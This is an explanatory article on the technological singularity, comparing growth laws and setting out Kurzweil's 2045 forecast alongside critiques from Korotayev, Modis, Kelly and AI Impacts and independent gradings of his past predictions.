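# The 21st-century singularity: Kurzweil's forecasts, Korotayev's re-analysis and the test against historical data

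## What a singularity is, and how the growth laws differ

The technological singularity is a supposed future period in which technology changes too fast, or too deeply, for anyone to foresee what follows. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil, its best-known forecaster, argues that technological change speeds up by a law of its own and places the singularity around 2045. Andrey Korotayev, a social scientist at HSE University in Moscow, analysed a list of milestones behind one of Kurzweil's charts, running from the first stars to the internet. But in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018), he expects the acceleration to end in the coming decades and the pace of change to begin a long decline.

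Kurzweil and Korotayev work from the same milestones, but they fit different curves to them and draw different conclusions from extending those curves past the last milestone. The word "singularity" adds to the confusion, because mathematicians use it for a point at which a formula's value grows without limit. Only some growth laws have such a point.

### Four laws of growth

Each law below describes a quantity y that changes with time t. The rate of change of y is written dy/dt, and each law relates that rate to the current value of y. The letters k, a, b, r and C are constants, y₀ is the starting value, K is a ceiling, t₀ is the date at which y reaches half that ceiling, and e is approximately 2.718 (exp[x] means e raised to the power x).

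| Law | Speed of change | Solution | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | dy/dt = ky | y = y₀ exp[kt] | Constant |
| Double exponential | dy/dt = a exp[bt] y | y = y₀ exp[(a/b)(exp[bt] − 1)] | Shrinks, but never reaches zero |
| Hyperbolic | dy/dt = ky² | y = C/(t* − t), with C = 1/k | Shrinks to zero at the date t* |
| Logistic (S-curve) | dy/dt = r(K − y)y | y = K/(1 + exp[−rK(t − t₀)]) | Lengthens; no doubling is possible above K/2 |

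In exponential growth, a quantity increases in proportion to its current size, like a bank balance earning compound interest. *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, by the computer scientist Ed Felten of Princeton CITP, gives typical doubling times: about 70 years at 1% annual growth and about 23 years at 3%. A larger growth rate k makes the curve steeper, but the formula gives a finite value for every date, so exponential growth has no singularity at any speed.

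In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate is proportional to y² instead of y, so a quantity that has doubled grows four times as fast, compared with twice as fast in exponential growth. Dividing both sides of the equation dy/dt = ky² by y² shows that the reciprocal 1/y falls at the constant rate k and must therefore reach zero on a definite date, t*. As 1/y approaches zero, y goes to infinity, so t* is the singularity date. The solution is y = C/(t* − t). In *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, Korotayev (2025) fits this formula to the milestones.

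Suppose 100 years remain before t*. The value is C/100, and it doubles when the denominator falls to 50, which takes 50 years. The next doubling takes 25 years and the one after that 12.5, since the doubling time is always half the remaining time. After ten doublings, the quantity is about a thousand times its original size and some 36 days are left, in which infinitely many doublings still occur under the formula. An exponential with a constant 50-year doubling time would only quadruple over the century.

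The double exponential lies between the two. Its growth rate itself rises exponentially, so doubling times shrink, but its value stays finite at every date. Kurzweil adopts this law in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He assumes that knowledge of how to build computers grows in proportion both to the available computing power and to the resources people put into computing, and that those resources grow exponentially. He also works out the hyperbolic case but rejects it because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy, and because he thinks the trends to date match a double exponential. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg asks why the resources should grow independently of knowledge. If greater knowledge also enlarged the economy that pays for the computers,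 Kurzweil's own equations could produce a singularity.

In the equation dy/dt = ky^φ, growth is exponential when φ = 1, and any φ even slightly above 1 produces a singularity, although perhaps a distant one. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, gives a formula for the waiting time, which comes to 1/[(φ − 1)k] for a quantity that starts at 1. With initial growth of 2% a year, the wait is 50 years if φ is 2, 500 years if φ is 1.1, and 5,000 years if φ is 1.01.

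Sandberg reports that the roboticist Hans Moravec found an even finer boundary. If dy/dt = (1 + ln y)y (ln is the natural logarithm), the solution is a double exponential, y = exp[exp[t] − 1]. If the logarithm is squared, the solution is y = exp[tan t], which becomes infinite a little after t = 1.57. Both curves start from 1. At t = 1, the double exponential has reached 5.6 and the second curve 4.7, so an observer with patchy data would have had little chance of telling which one she was on. At t = 1.5, the double exponential is at about 33 and the second curve at about 1.3 million.

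Some economists treat an infinite result as reason enough to discard an equation. Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen, in work that Sandberg discusses, require that knowledge never become infinite in finite time and never start from nothing at a finite date in the past. An exponent above 1 breaks the first condition and an exponent below 1 breaks the second, so only exponential growth meets both. Sandberg thinks these requirements are too strict. Newton's theory of gravity also has mathematical singularities, which physicists treat as limits of the theory while still accepting its predictions elsewhere. A hyperbola can likewise describe growth well for a long time and stop applying before t*. However, the formula then can't be used to predict what happens near t*, which is the part people want to know about.

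The logistic law limits growth through the factor K − y, where K is the ceiling. While y is small, this factor hardly differs from K, and growth is nearly exponential. The factor shrinks as y rises, and after the curve passes its inflection point at half the ceiling, each year adds less than the year before. Sandberg gives the example of knowledge, where if the universe holds only a limited number of useful facts, each new one becomes harder to find as fewer remain.

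### Reading the curves on a chart

On ordinary axes, exponential, double exponential and hyperbolic growth all look much like the lower half of an S-curve, flat for a long time and then steep. Logarithmic axes help to tell them apart. They give equal space to equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100.

When only the vertical axis is logarithmic, an exponential is a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. An S-curve starts as a straight line and then flattens. A hyperbola bends upward and becomes vertical at t*. A double exponential also bends upward, so an upward bend alone is not enough to tell the two apart. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers and found such a bend. Speed per thousand dollars doubled every three years before 1950, then every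 two years, and then every year. He interpreted this as a double exponential. Kendiukhov treats an upward departure from the straight line on the same kind of chart as a possible sign that a finite-time singularity is approaching.

With two logarithmic axes, the horizontal axis has to show the time remaining before t* instead of the calendar year. A hyperbola then becomes a straight line, because every tenfold cut in the remaining time brings a tenfold rise in y. An exponential becomes a curve that is almost level near t* and falls steeply further back. However, one must choose t* before drawing the chart. Moving t* by a few decades visibly shifts only the most recent points, not milestones millions of years back. Most of a very long record can therefore support the hyperbolic shape but does very little to determine the date.

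An S-curve can pass for an exponential early on because its growth rate falls slowly at first. At a tenth of the ceiling, a growth rate that started at 3% a year is still 2.7%, and ordinary noise in the data will hide the difference. An early S-curve can also pass for a hyperbola if the data cover a short period, because both are then nearly straight lines on a chart with one logarithmic axis. Between 200 and 180 years before its singularity, for example, a hyperbola's growth rate rises only from 0.5% to about 0.56% a year. Over longer periods, S-curves can also combine into a larger curve. Sandberg cites François Meyer and Jacques Vallée, who argued in 1975 that growth in fields such as power, speed and typesetting was probably hyperbolic overall, though it consisted of smaller logistic curves for individual technologies.

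Researchers in this debate usually report how well a curve fits the data as R², the share of variance it explains. R² is 1 minus the ratio of two sums, the squared distances between the data points and the curve over the squared distances between the points and their average. It equals 1 for a curve that passes through every point and 0 for one that fits no better than a flat line at the average. On the milestone list, Korotayev obtains 0.999 for a hyperbola and 0.2755 for an exponential.

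That result is decisive against the simple exponential, but the comparison leaves out the double exponential, which Kurzweil derives in his appendix. R² also tends to be high when data cover an enormous range. If points are spread evenly across eight powers of ten and a curve misses every one by a factor of two, R² measured on a logarithmic scale is still about 0.98. And since R² is calculated only from points already in the data, a near-perfect value doesn't guarantee that the curve will fit later years.

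### Where the word comes from

The term comes from an obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. Kurzweil's 2001 essay prints the remark as von Neumann's own words, but Ulam was summarizing the conversation, without quotation marks or a date. He gave no growth law or forecast with it.

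The British statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The paper defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one. Good used the term "intelligence explosion" for the runaway improvement that would follow.

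Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, linked the word "singularity" to the creation of greater than human intelligence. By Kurzweil's account, Vinge wrote of an approaching technological "singularity" in his 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime*. In 1993 he told a symposium organised by NASA that the event would come about mainly through entities of greater than human intelligence, but he offered no equations. In 2001 Kurzweil defined the singularity as technological change so rapid and profound that it ruptures human history. He added that there is no rupture in mathematical terms, because growth rates become extraordinarily large but "remain finite", which means that his singularity is not a mathematical one. His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* brought the idea to a wide public.

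Felten goes further and writes that virtually nothing in nature or human affairs grows faster than exponentially over time. A mathematical singularity needs such growth. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, objected in a comment under the post that world population once grew by 0.001% a year, then 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%. If those figures are even roughly right, Felten's generalisation fails, since an exponential has a constant growth rate. Christiano expected resource limits and slowing technological progress to stop this acceleration eventually, and thought the open question was whether growth could first reach 10% or 100% a year.

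### Three claims under one name

Sandberg counts nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature and finds that most of the discussion focuses on accelerating change, an intelligence explosion and a prediction horizon. Writers often combine these, but one can be true while the others are false.

Sandberg classes Kurzweil's view as accelerating change, the claim that technology grows exponentially or faster and that the economy and society change with it. He puts authors who expect an S-curve, and who use "singularity" for its inflection point, in a separate category, where Korotayev's reading of the milestones also belongs. Another category is infinite progress in finite time. Few people, if any, find that plausible, so the dispute is mainly about what will replace hyperbolic growth as t* approaches.

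Good's claim about self-improving machines does not require any prior acceleration, as Kendiukhov's model shows. While human engineers of fixed ability I improve an artificial intelligence of level A, its growth follows dA/dt = kIA, an ordinary exponential. Once A exceeds I, the AI takes over the engineering, so A replaces I and the equation becomes dA/dt = kA², which is hyperbolic. If A had been doubling every 18 months until then, the formula would reach infinity about 2.2 years after the handover. Kendiukhov gives these numbers only as an illustration. The data before the handover could look like a plain exponential, and he accepts that the current trend alone cannot determine which law will follow. He also distinguishes this "strong" singularity from a "weak" one, in which machine intelligence merely exceeds human intelligence and for which slow, linear progress would be enough.

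The prediction horizon, which Sandberg associates with Vinge, is the idea that rapid change or superhuman intelligence would make the future impossible to predict from present knowledge, whatever the shape of the growth curve. Kurzweil, by contrast, thinks that people today can still say meaningful things about life after the singularity. Sandberg concludes that historical data on the rate of change can probably neither support nor refute a prediction horizon or an intelligence explosion, because such data can test only claims about a large-scale process that is already under way. Accelerating change is the only claim of that kind, so it is the one that records of milestones, population and economic output can test.

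## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and the date 2045

Kurzweil's case for accelerating change depends on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that evolution and technology speed up because each stage's products help to build the next. He set the law out in his 2001 essay and developed it in *The Singularity Is Near*. He uses it to explain a century of growth in computing and to justify extending that growth to 2045. Justifying the extension requires much more of the law, because it must then rule out a slowdown as well as account for the past.

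### Why the curve should keep rising

Kurzweil argues that technology accelerates because people use each generation of tools to make a better one. In his contribution to Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he points out that engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, whereas later engineers used computers that filled in many details of the next generation's design. He sees the same feedback in biology, where DNA recorded the results of evolution and, once the main animal body plans existed, organs such as the brain could evolve faster. In his view, technology continues an acceleration that began with life.

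Kurzweil estimated in 2001 that the overall rate of technical progress was doubling about every ten years. He concluded that the twenty-first century would bring some 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000, and that the twentieth had brought only about 25. Doubling the rate exactly every ten years gives roughly 14,800 years for the twenty-first century and 14 for the twentieth. The ratio is about a thousand because ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, so the comparison adds no evidence for the assumed doubling time. Kurzweil used the milestone charts to try to measure the acceleration over longer periods.

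The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, thinks the reasoning becomes absurd if taken literally. He reads Kurzweil as claiming that progress doubles in 14 years, again in the next 7, and so on. Intervals that kept halving would add up to 28 years, so progress would become infinite around 2028. This objection applies to hyperbolic growth, but Kurzweil proposed exponential growth, with a rate that doubles every decade. Starting in 2000, the first 20 years' worth of progress at the 2000 rate takes about 12.5 years, and the next three equal amounts take 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. These intervals get shorter, but their sum grows without limit, so there is no date at which progress becomes infinite.

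Kurzweil accepts that no single technology grows exponentially forever. Each follows an S-curve, levelling off as engineers exhaust its potential, and growth continues because they switch to another technology. In Kurzweil's example, transistors took over when manufacturers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes without losing the vacuum. He counts five such "paradigms" in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, describes only the fifth. In 2001 he expected it to end by 2019 and named three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made from carbon nanotubes, as the sixth paradigm.

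The switch from one paradigm to the next is the weakest part of Kurzweil's argument. He argues that the pressure to find a replacement rises as the old technology nears its limit, and his evidence is that people have found one four times. Pressure gives people a reason to search, but it can't guarantee that a better technology exists or that they will find it in time.

Kurzweil also has to explain why the whole series won't run out of resources, as rabbits do after multiplying in a new habitat. He argues that a technological process draws on its own growing stock of methods and on the variety of its surroundings, including human ingenuity and changing markets, and that neither is close to its limit. Matter and energy do limit computation, but he calculates that civilisation won't approach that limit this century. He and his critics therefore agree that the curve must flatten at some point,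 but not on whether this will happen before or after 2045.

### The equations

Kurzweil's mathematical model covers computing only. It has two variables: V, the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, V = c₁W, and that knowledge grows in proportion to power, dW/dt = c₂V. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

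dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so W = W₀ exp[c₁c₂t].

This is an ordinary exponential. It can't reproduce the shrinking doubling times in Kurzweil's data, so he adds the exponentially growing resources that people put into computing, N = c₃ exp[c₄t]. Knowledge now grows in proportion to N times V:

dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃ exp[c₄t] W.

The growth rate of W, c₁c₂c₃ exp[c₄t], itself rises exponentially, so W is a double exponential. Neither version of the model has a finite-time singularity. Sandberg questions the model's assumption that N grows independently of W.

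Kurzweil's 2001 essay contains an algebra error. The formula he calls a double exponential simplifies to an exponential of t², whose growth rate rises linearly rather than exponentially. The appendix to The Singularity Is Near has the correct solution.

In the appendix Kurzweil also derives the double exponential from the value of a network. He takes the value of a network with n members to be proportional to n log n, and adds a term of that form, W ln W, to the growth equation. Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, had proposed n² instead. Kurzweil thinks this is too high, because the internet does not become twice as valuable to him when it doubles in size. If he had used Metcalfe's n², the equation would contain a W² term and have a singularity.

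For the data themselves Kurzweil fits a curve. If S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, then

log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.

The formula gives these values:

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | about 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 14 months |
| 2023 | 10¹⁶ | 11 months |
| 2045 | 2 × 10²⁴ | 8 months |

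Kurzweil's dates depend on this price-performance curve. He fitted it to twentieth-century machines, and everything after 2000 is extrapolation. From 2000 onwards he also changed what he was counting, assuming the kind of calculation that neural networks use, which he thought was at least 100 times cheaper than calculation on an ordinary processor. By his own estimate, a 100-fold improvement then took about six years.

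### How the calculation reaches 2045

The 2045 date depends on an estimate of human brainpower. In 2001 Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second for one brain. By 2005 he was using 10¹⁶ for a simulation that reproduces what each brain region does. Simulating every neuron and connection in detail would take about 10¹⁹. At 10¹⁶ per brain, ten billion people together perform 10²⁶ calculations per second.

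The research group AI Impacts, in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), reconstructed the remaining steps from the book. Kurzweil expects $1,000 to buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s. He also expects the world to spend a trillion dollars a year on computation by 2030, up from more than $100 billion when he wrote. A trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, so the computers built in one year would perform 10²⁶ calculations per second, as many as all human brains combined. By the mid-2040s, he expects $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, so one year's new computers would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

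Kurzweil puts the singularity in 2045. He expects the machine intelligence created that year to be "one billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today". He describes the singularity as the time when machines redesign themselves so quickly that unenhanced people can no longer follow. But he calculates the date from hardware prices, spending and a threshold, and self-redesign is not an input.

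Kurzweil expects the machines built each year to match all human brains by the early 2030s, but he holds that this would not yet expand human intelligence profoundly enough to count as a singularity. AI Impacts could find no clear reason why he requires a billionfold excess, and a thousandfold or millionfold one might already transform society. Its reconstruction also shows that he compares one year's production of computers with the total stock of brains, when he should use the total stock of computers. The error is probably minor if computers last only a few years.

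A larger problem with the curve is that the book gives two dates, about four years apart, for computers to reach a billion times humanity's capacity. Going from 10¹⁷ calculations per second for $1,000 in the early 2030s to 10²⁶ in the mid-2040s requires a doubling every five or six months, but the appendix formula has doubling times of eight to ten months in those years. The formula gives more than 10¹⁸ by 2030 but doesn't reach 10²⁶ until about 2049, the date Kurzweil himself gives in the appendix. Under the formula, a trillion dollars' worth of computers built in 2045 would have about 24 million times humanity's capacity.

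Kurzweil argues that even large errors in his estimate of the brain's computing capacity would move his dates only a little. Whether he is right depends on how fast the cost of computing falls. The table shows when $1 trillion would buy a billion times humanity's computing capacity under three estimates of the brain's capacity, each 1,000 times the previous one. The first row uses Kurzweil's formula. The other two rows start from the formula's 2005 value and keep the doubling time constant.

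| Cost trend | Brain = 10¹³ | Brain = 10¹⁶ | Brain = 10¹⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's formula | 2042 | 2049 | 2055 |
| Doubling every year | 2046 | 2056 | 2066 |
| Doubling every two years | 2087 | 2107 | 2127 |

Under Kurzweil's formula, a thousandfold error in his estimate of the brain's computing capacity shifts the date by six or seven years. With a constant two-year doubling time, the shift would be twenty years, because a factor of 1,000 is about ten doublings. A thousandfold change in spending or in the threshold has the same effect. The growth trend matters far more. If computing kept a constant two-year doubling time, the central date would move into the next century. Kurzweil's confidence in 2045 therefore depends mostly on his confidence that doubling times will continue to shrink.

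Kurzweil separately expects a computer to pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, a judge converses with a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart. Passing it requires computing power equivalent to only one human brain, but it also requires software. He argues that the resolution of brain scanners and the size of brain databases double about every year, and that working models soon follow the data, so researchers will understand the brain well enough by the end of the 2020s. AI Impacts notes that he shows this understanding is growing but does not measure how much remains, which makes it hard to tell whether software would arrive on the same schedule as hardware. Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045* reports that he described 2029 as the date for human-level AI and 2045 as the date when people multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with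 it. Achieving human-level AI in 2029 would not test the calculation behind the 2045 date.

### Computing since 2005

Kurzweil has continued to update the curve. In a talk quoted in *Ray Kurzweil*, a web page that follows his statements from 2022 to 2025, he says that computation per constant dollar increased 75 quadrillion-fold between the German engineer Konrad Zuse's Z2 of 1939 and a current Nvidia chip. That is about 56 doublings, or one every 18 months on average if the endpoint is 2024.

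His formula would have produced 59 doublings over the same period. By his own figures, growth has fallen short of the curve by a factor of about seven, which puts it two and a half years behind. That is a small error for an extrapolation of more than twenty years, and it is evidence against the view that computing would stall soon after 2005.

The double exponential is harder to confirm. If computing followed the formula until 2005, 40 of the 56 doublings had occurred by then. The other 16 took 14 months each, about the pace the formula gives for the start of the century, so growth stayed fast but no longer accelerated. This result depends heavily on a single old machine, the Z2. If it delivered ten times less per dollar than the formula gives for 1939, the doublings since 2005 took almost 18 months each, and growth slowed down. If it delivered ten times more, they took just under 12 months,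 as the formula requires. The total gain since 1939 is therefore compatible with steady, slowing or accelerating growth since 2005, and these lead to very different dates for the singularity.

It is also difficult to compare chips built for different jobs. The seven most recent points on an updated version of Kurzweil's chart are all Nvidia graphics processors, which perform many simple operations at once and are well suited to neural networks, unlike a general-purpose computer from 2005. In the same talk, Kurzweil multiplies the hardware gain by gains in software to reach "millions of quadrillion-fold" improvements. Better software may matter just as much to users, but it isn't part of the price-performance curve and can't make up for a shortfall in it. Nvidia's processors are still integrated circuits, so computing has continued to improve within Kurzweil's fifth paradigm. The nanotube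 circuits he expected to replace it have not yet done so.

Kurzweil is not always careful about the size of the gain either. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he called it a trillionfold over the previous century and said the Depression and the world wars had no visible effect on it. His formula gives a gain of about 250 trillionfold for the twentieth century. That is about 250 times larger, or eight more doublings, though the difference hardly shows on a logarithmic chart.

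The cost of sustaining the trend has also changed. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) discuss economists' finding that research productivity may be halving about every 13 years across many fields, with Moore's law among the main examples. In Kurzweil's equations, this would mean that c₂, the knowledge gained per unit of effort, is falling, whereas he treats it as a constant. Resources would then have to double every 13 years just to hold the growth rate steady, and doubling times would shrink only if spending rose faster than that. If c₂ is falling, Kurzweil has overestimated how much acceleration a given rise in spending produces.

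His sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), keeps both dates. PC Gamer reported in *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045* that he still considered 2029 accurate for human-level AI. But the description of 2045 has changed. According to the publisher's summary, people will by then connect their brains directly to AI and enhance their intelligence a millionfold. The 2005 figure was a billion, and it compared the intelligence of the machines produced in one year with that of all humanity. These are different quantities, so the smaller number is not necessarily a retreat. But if the original calculation had set the threshold at a million times humanity's intelligence, his formula would have reached it about seven years sooner.

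### Modis: every exponential ends in an S-curve

Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster whose collected milestones Kurzweil used in his book, is the most persistent critic of the law. In *There Will Be No Singularity*, Modis (2011) argues that every exponential in a real growth process is the early part of an S-curve. He calculates that when an S-curve has reached 13% of its ceiling, the matching exponential is 15% higher, a gap an observer should be able to detect. A dramatic trend that still looks exponential at that point can grow only about sevenfold more.

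*Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) applies this to actual trends. Cumulative oil production in the United States closely followed an exponential curve from 1859 to 1951, then fell below it. In the early 1930s, when cars had almost entirely replaced horses in personal transport, cumulative production was at 7% of its eventual ceiling, so it could still rise fourteenfold. Based on Gordon Moore's expectation of three more generations, Modis concluded that the number of transistors per chip would rise less than eightfold. Kurzweil's forecast requires price-performance to rise more than ten trillionfold between 2005 and 2045.

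Modis's argument is well supported for single technologies, and Kurzweil agrees with him there. But the general rule assumes a single S-curve whose ceiling is close enough to affect the data. An exponential that shows no bend could be at 10% of its ceiling or at a billionth of it. For Moore's law, Modis fixed the ceiling in advance by requiring his curve to level off by the late 2020s. The fit therefore shows what a slowdown by then would look like, but it can't be evidence that one is coming.

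Kurzweil replies that new technologies take over from old ones, so the ceiling of one S-curve does not limit the series. Modis answers that such a series also has a ceiling, because successive S-curves, separated by periods of slow growth, combine into a larger S-curve that levels off too. He uses the length of the smaller curves to locate the present on the larger one, since they last longest near its middle and are shorter towards both ends. By his rule, when the life cycles of products shrink to 30% of the longest, the technology behind them is about 87% exhausted.

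Kurzweil takes ever shorter paradigms as a sign of acceleration, while for Modis they can be a sign that growth is running out. Kurzweil's own history of computing fits neither account neatly, because its paradigms have not become shorter. The first four lasted about 17 years each on average, from the 1890 census to about 1958, and the fifth, the integrated circuit, has lasted more than sixty. By Modis's rule, a paradigm that outlasts all the others should lie near the middle of the larger curve, but five cases are too few to trust the rule.

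Modis's own forecasts show how hard it is to find a ceiling before a curve reaches it. In 2005 he estimated that internet use in the United States had levelled off at 72% of the population. Fisher and Severini put the figure at about 92% two decades later and still rising. An S-curve was the right kind of curve, since a percentage can't exceed 100, but he placed the ceiling much too low. Fisher and Severini add that S-curves suit quantities with a built-in maximum, whereas for the long history of technology, whether a maximum exists is the point in dispute. By their account, Kurzweil maintains that he and Modis differ only about how long the S-curves will take to level off. That is a fair description, so a good fit to the exponential part can't show which of them is right.

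### Kelly: the singularity is always near

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, raised a different objection in his essay "The Singularity Is Always Near". An exponential curve has the same shape everywhere, so it has no special point at which growth takes off. From any point on it, the past looks flat and the future looks steep. Kurzweil's comparison of centuries illustrates this. If progress doubles every decade, the next hundred years will always contain about a thousand times as much progress as the last hundred, whether the starting year is 1800, 1900 or 2000.

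Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, agrees that the curve is smooth and that his claim has nothing to do with infinity. He compares the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, which is difficult to see past from outside although nothing becomes infinite there. He argues that a point on the curve is special because of the effects growth has there. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists were interested. Ten years later, growth from 10 million nodes to 80 million looked identical on a logarithmic chart but changed everyday life.

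This answers Kelly's mathematical point, but if the curve has no special date, 2045 depends entirely on the level of computing power at which society is supposed to be transformed. That level is the billionfold excess for which AI Impacts could find no clear reason.

The exchange also concerned a chart of milestones with logarithmic scales on both axes, which the journalist Kevin Drum had extended into the future. Kurzweil called the extension "utterly invalid". He argued that a straight line can be extended only if the time axis is linear, and only after checking that new technologies are available to continue the trend. The chart was meant to show that acceleration had occurred, not to date anything. His restriction also rules out Korotayev's approach to the same milestones, since a hyperbola is straight only on a chart with two logarithmic axes.

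### The choice of technologies

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked whether Kurzweil had chosen data points to fit the curves he wanted. Kurzweil replied that adding more machines makes the trend clearer, and challenged Lanier to find a calculating device from around 1901 that offers better value than one from 2001. This reply is convincing for the overall rise but less so for the bend in the curve, which separates a double exponential from an ordinary one and depends on much smaller differences. Kurzweil's 2001 chart used 49 "famous" computers, and machines often become famous because they outperform others of their time.

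*The Singularity Is Near* includes many other exponential charts, such as those of memory prices, processor speeds, internet hosts and DNA databases. The reviewer in *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, posted on the forum LessWrong, suspects that Kurzweil cherry-picked these technologies and left out the many that didn't follow his law. More data on computers can't answer this objection, because the missing evidence concerns other fields.

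In his answer to Lanier, Kurzweil admits that transport, one such field, has reached the top of an S-curve, and explains that communication technology now serves many of the purposes people used to travel for. He writes that exponential growth belongs specifically to the processing and movement of information. Yet in 2001 he had applied the law to "all of technology, indeed to any true evolutionary process". The narrower version is easier to defend and still covers computing, but it no longer gives a rate of progress for medicine, manufacturing or transport, where he expects much of the transformation to happen.

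## How Kurzweil's dated predictions have turned out

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. His descriptions cover schools, war, medicine and the arts as well as computers, including many fields that his later, narrower version of the law leaves out. Two of the four dates have passed. Different graders have marked between 30% and 86% of his predictions for 2009 as right.

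### The gradings

The 86% figure is Kurzweil's own. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he divided his forecast for 2009 into 147 predictions and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups add up to 86%. *Futurist predictions*, a review of futurists' track records, quotes the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, repeating the figure.

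Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted people other than Kurzweil to grade the same predictions, so he asked for volunteers on the forum LessWrong and on Reddit. *Assessing Kurzweil* reports the results. According to the companion post, Armstrong split the text into 172 statements and sent them to each volunteer in a different random order. The scale ran from 1 (true) to 5 (false), with 3 for "cannot decide". Nine of the eighteen volunteers returned grades. One graded all 172 statements and another only ten, and together the nine produced 531 grades, about three per statement. A second group, on the volunteering site Youtopia, chose which statements to grade and produced 204 grades.

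Armstrong later repeated the exercise for 2019, with 34 graders assessing 105 statements. They gave 3,078 grades, about 29 per statement, so these results depend much less on any one person's opinion. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* lists the results as 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false.

| Graders | Year predicted | Statements | True or mostly true | Partly true or undecided | False or mostly false |
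|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 171 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

Armstrong measured agreement on the 2019 list by the standard deviation of the grades for each statement. It would be 0 if everyone gave the same grade, 1.4 if the grades were spread evenly over the scale, and 2 if half the graders chose "true" and half "false". The average was 0.97, which is moderate agreement. Graders differed most, at 1.7, on whether computing was so widespread that lacking a computer was rarely a problem for students. They agreed completely on five statements, which all concerned lifelike virtual presence or touch at a distance, and marked them all false.

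### Why the marks differ

IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* found scoring his predictions difficult and contentious. Disagreement over whether to credit late arrivals explains little of the gap. Kurzweil argues that he dated his predictions by decade, so something that arrived a year or two after 2009 should count as essentially correct. Without those 12 predictions, his score would still be 78%, and Armstrong had already told his graders to accept anything that came true by 2011.

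Most of the difference must come from the 115 predictions Kurzweil marked entirely correct. Many contain words such as "common" or "routinely", which he interprets generously. He had predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and his evidence includes a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He also says he was correct that telephone calls would routinely include high-resolution moving images, though he concedes that most American mobile networks did not yet offer video calls. He supports his claim that at least half of all transactions would take place online by citing the foreign exchange markets, where the sums are enormous but few ordinary people trade.

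Kurzweil is similarly lenient in judging his economic forecast. He predicted ten years of "continuous economic expansion and prosperity", apart from occasional corrections, and marked this correct, although his own table shows that output per person in the United States fell in 2008 and real output fell by 2.4% in 2009. The New Atlantis reports that Alex Knapp reviewed the 2009 predictions for Forbes and found most of them wrong. The magazine picks a similar forecast of continued expansion as its favourite.

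Armstrong's rules, by contrast, tended to count vague predictions against Kurzweil, because he asked graders to consider what a reader in 1999 would have understood and to give no benefit of the doubt. One commenter on the results suspected that some graders also didn't know which products were already on sale. The choice of graders matters, since the two groups of volunteers had nearly the same instructions but their results differed by 12 points. Kurzweil complains that critics pick out his failures, and mentions one who listed three accurate predictions and five false ones out of 147.

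Scores also depend on how the grader divides the text. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would remain mostly conventional. He counted this as one wrong prediction in his own review. Armstrong's graders saw two statements, and one who marked both recalls judging the first false and the second true. Splitting can also lower a score, as it did on the 2019 list, where virtual reality fell short and every statement that depended on it failed too.

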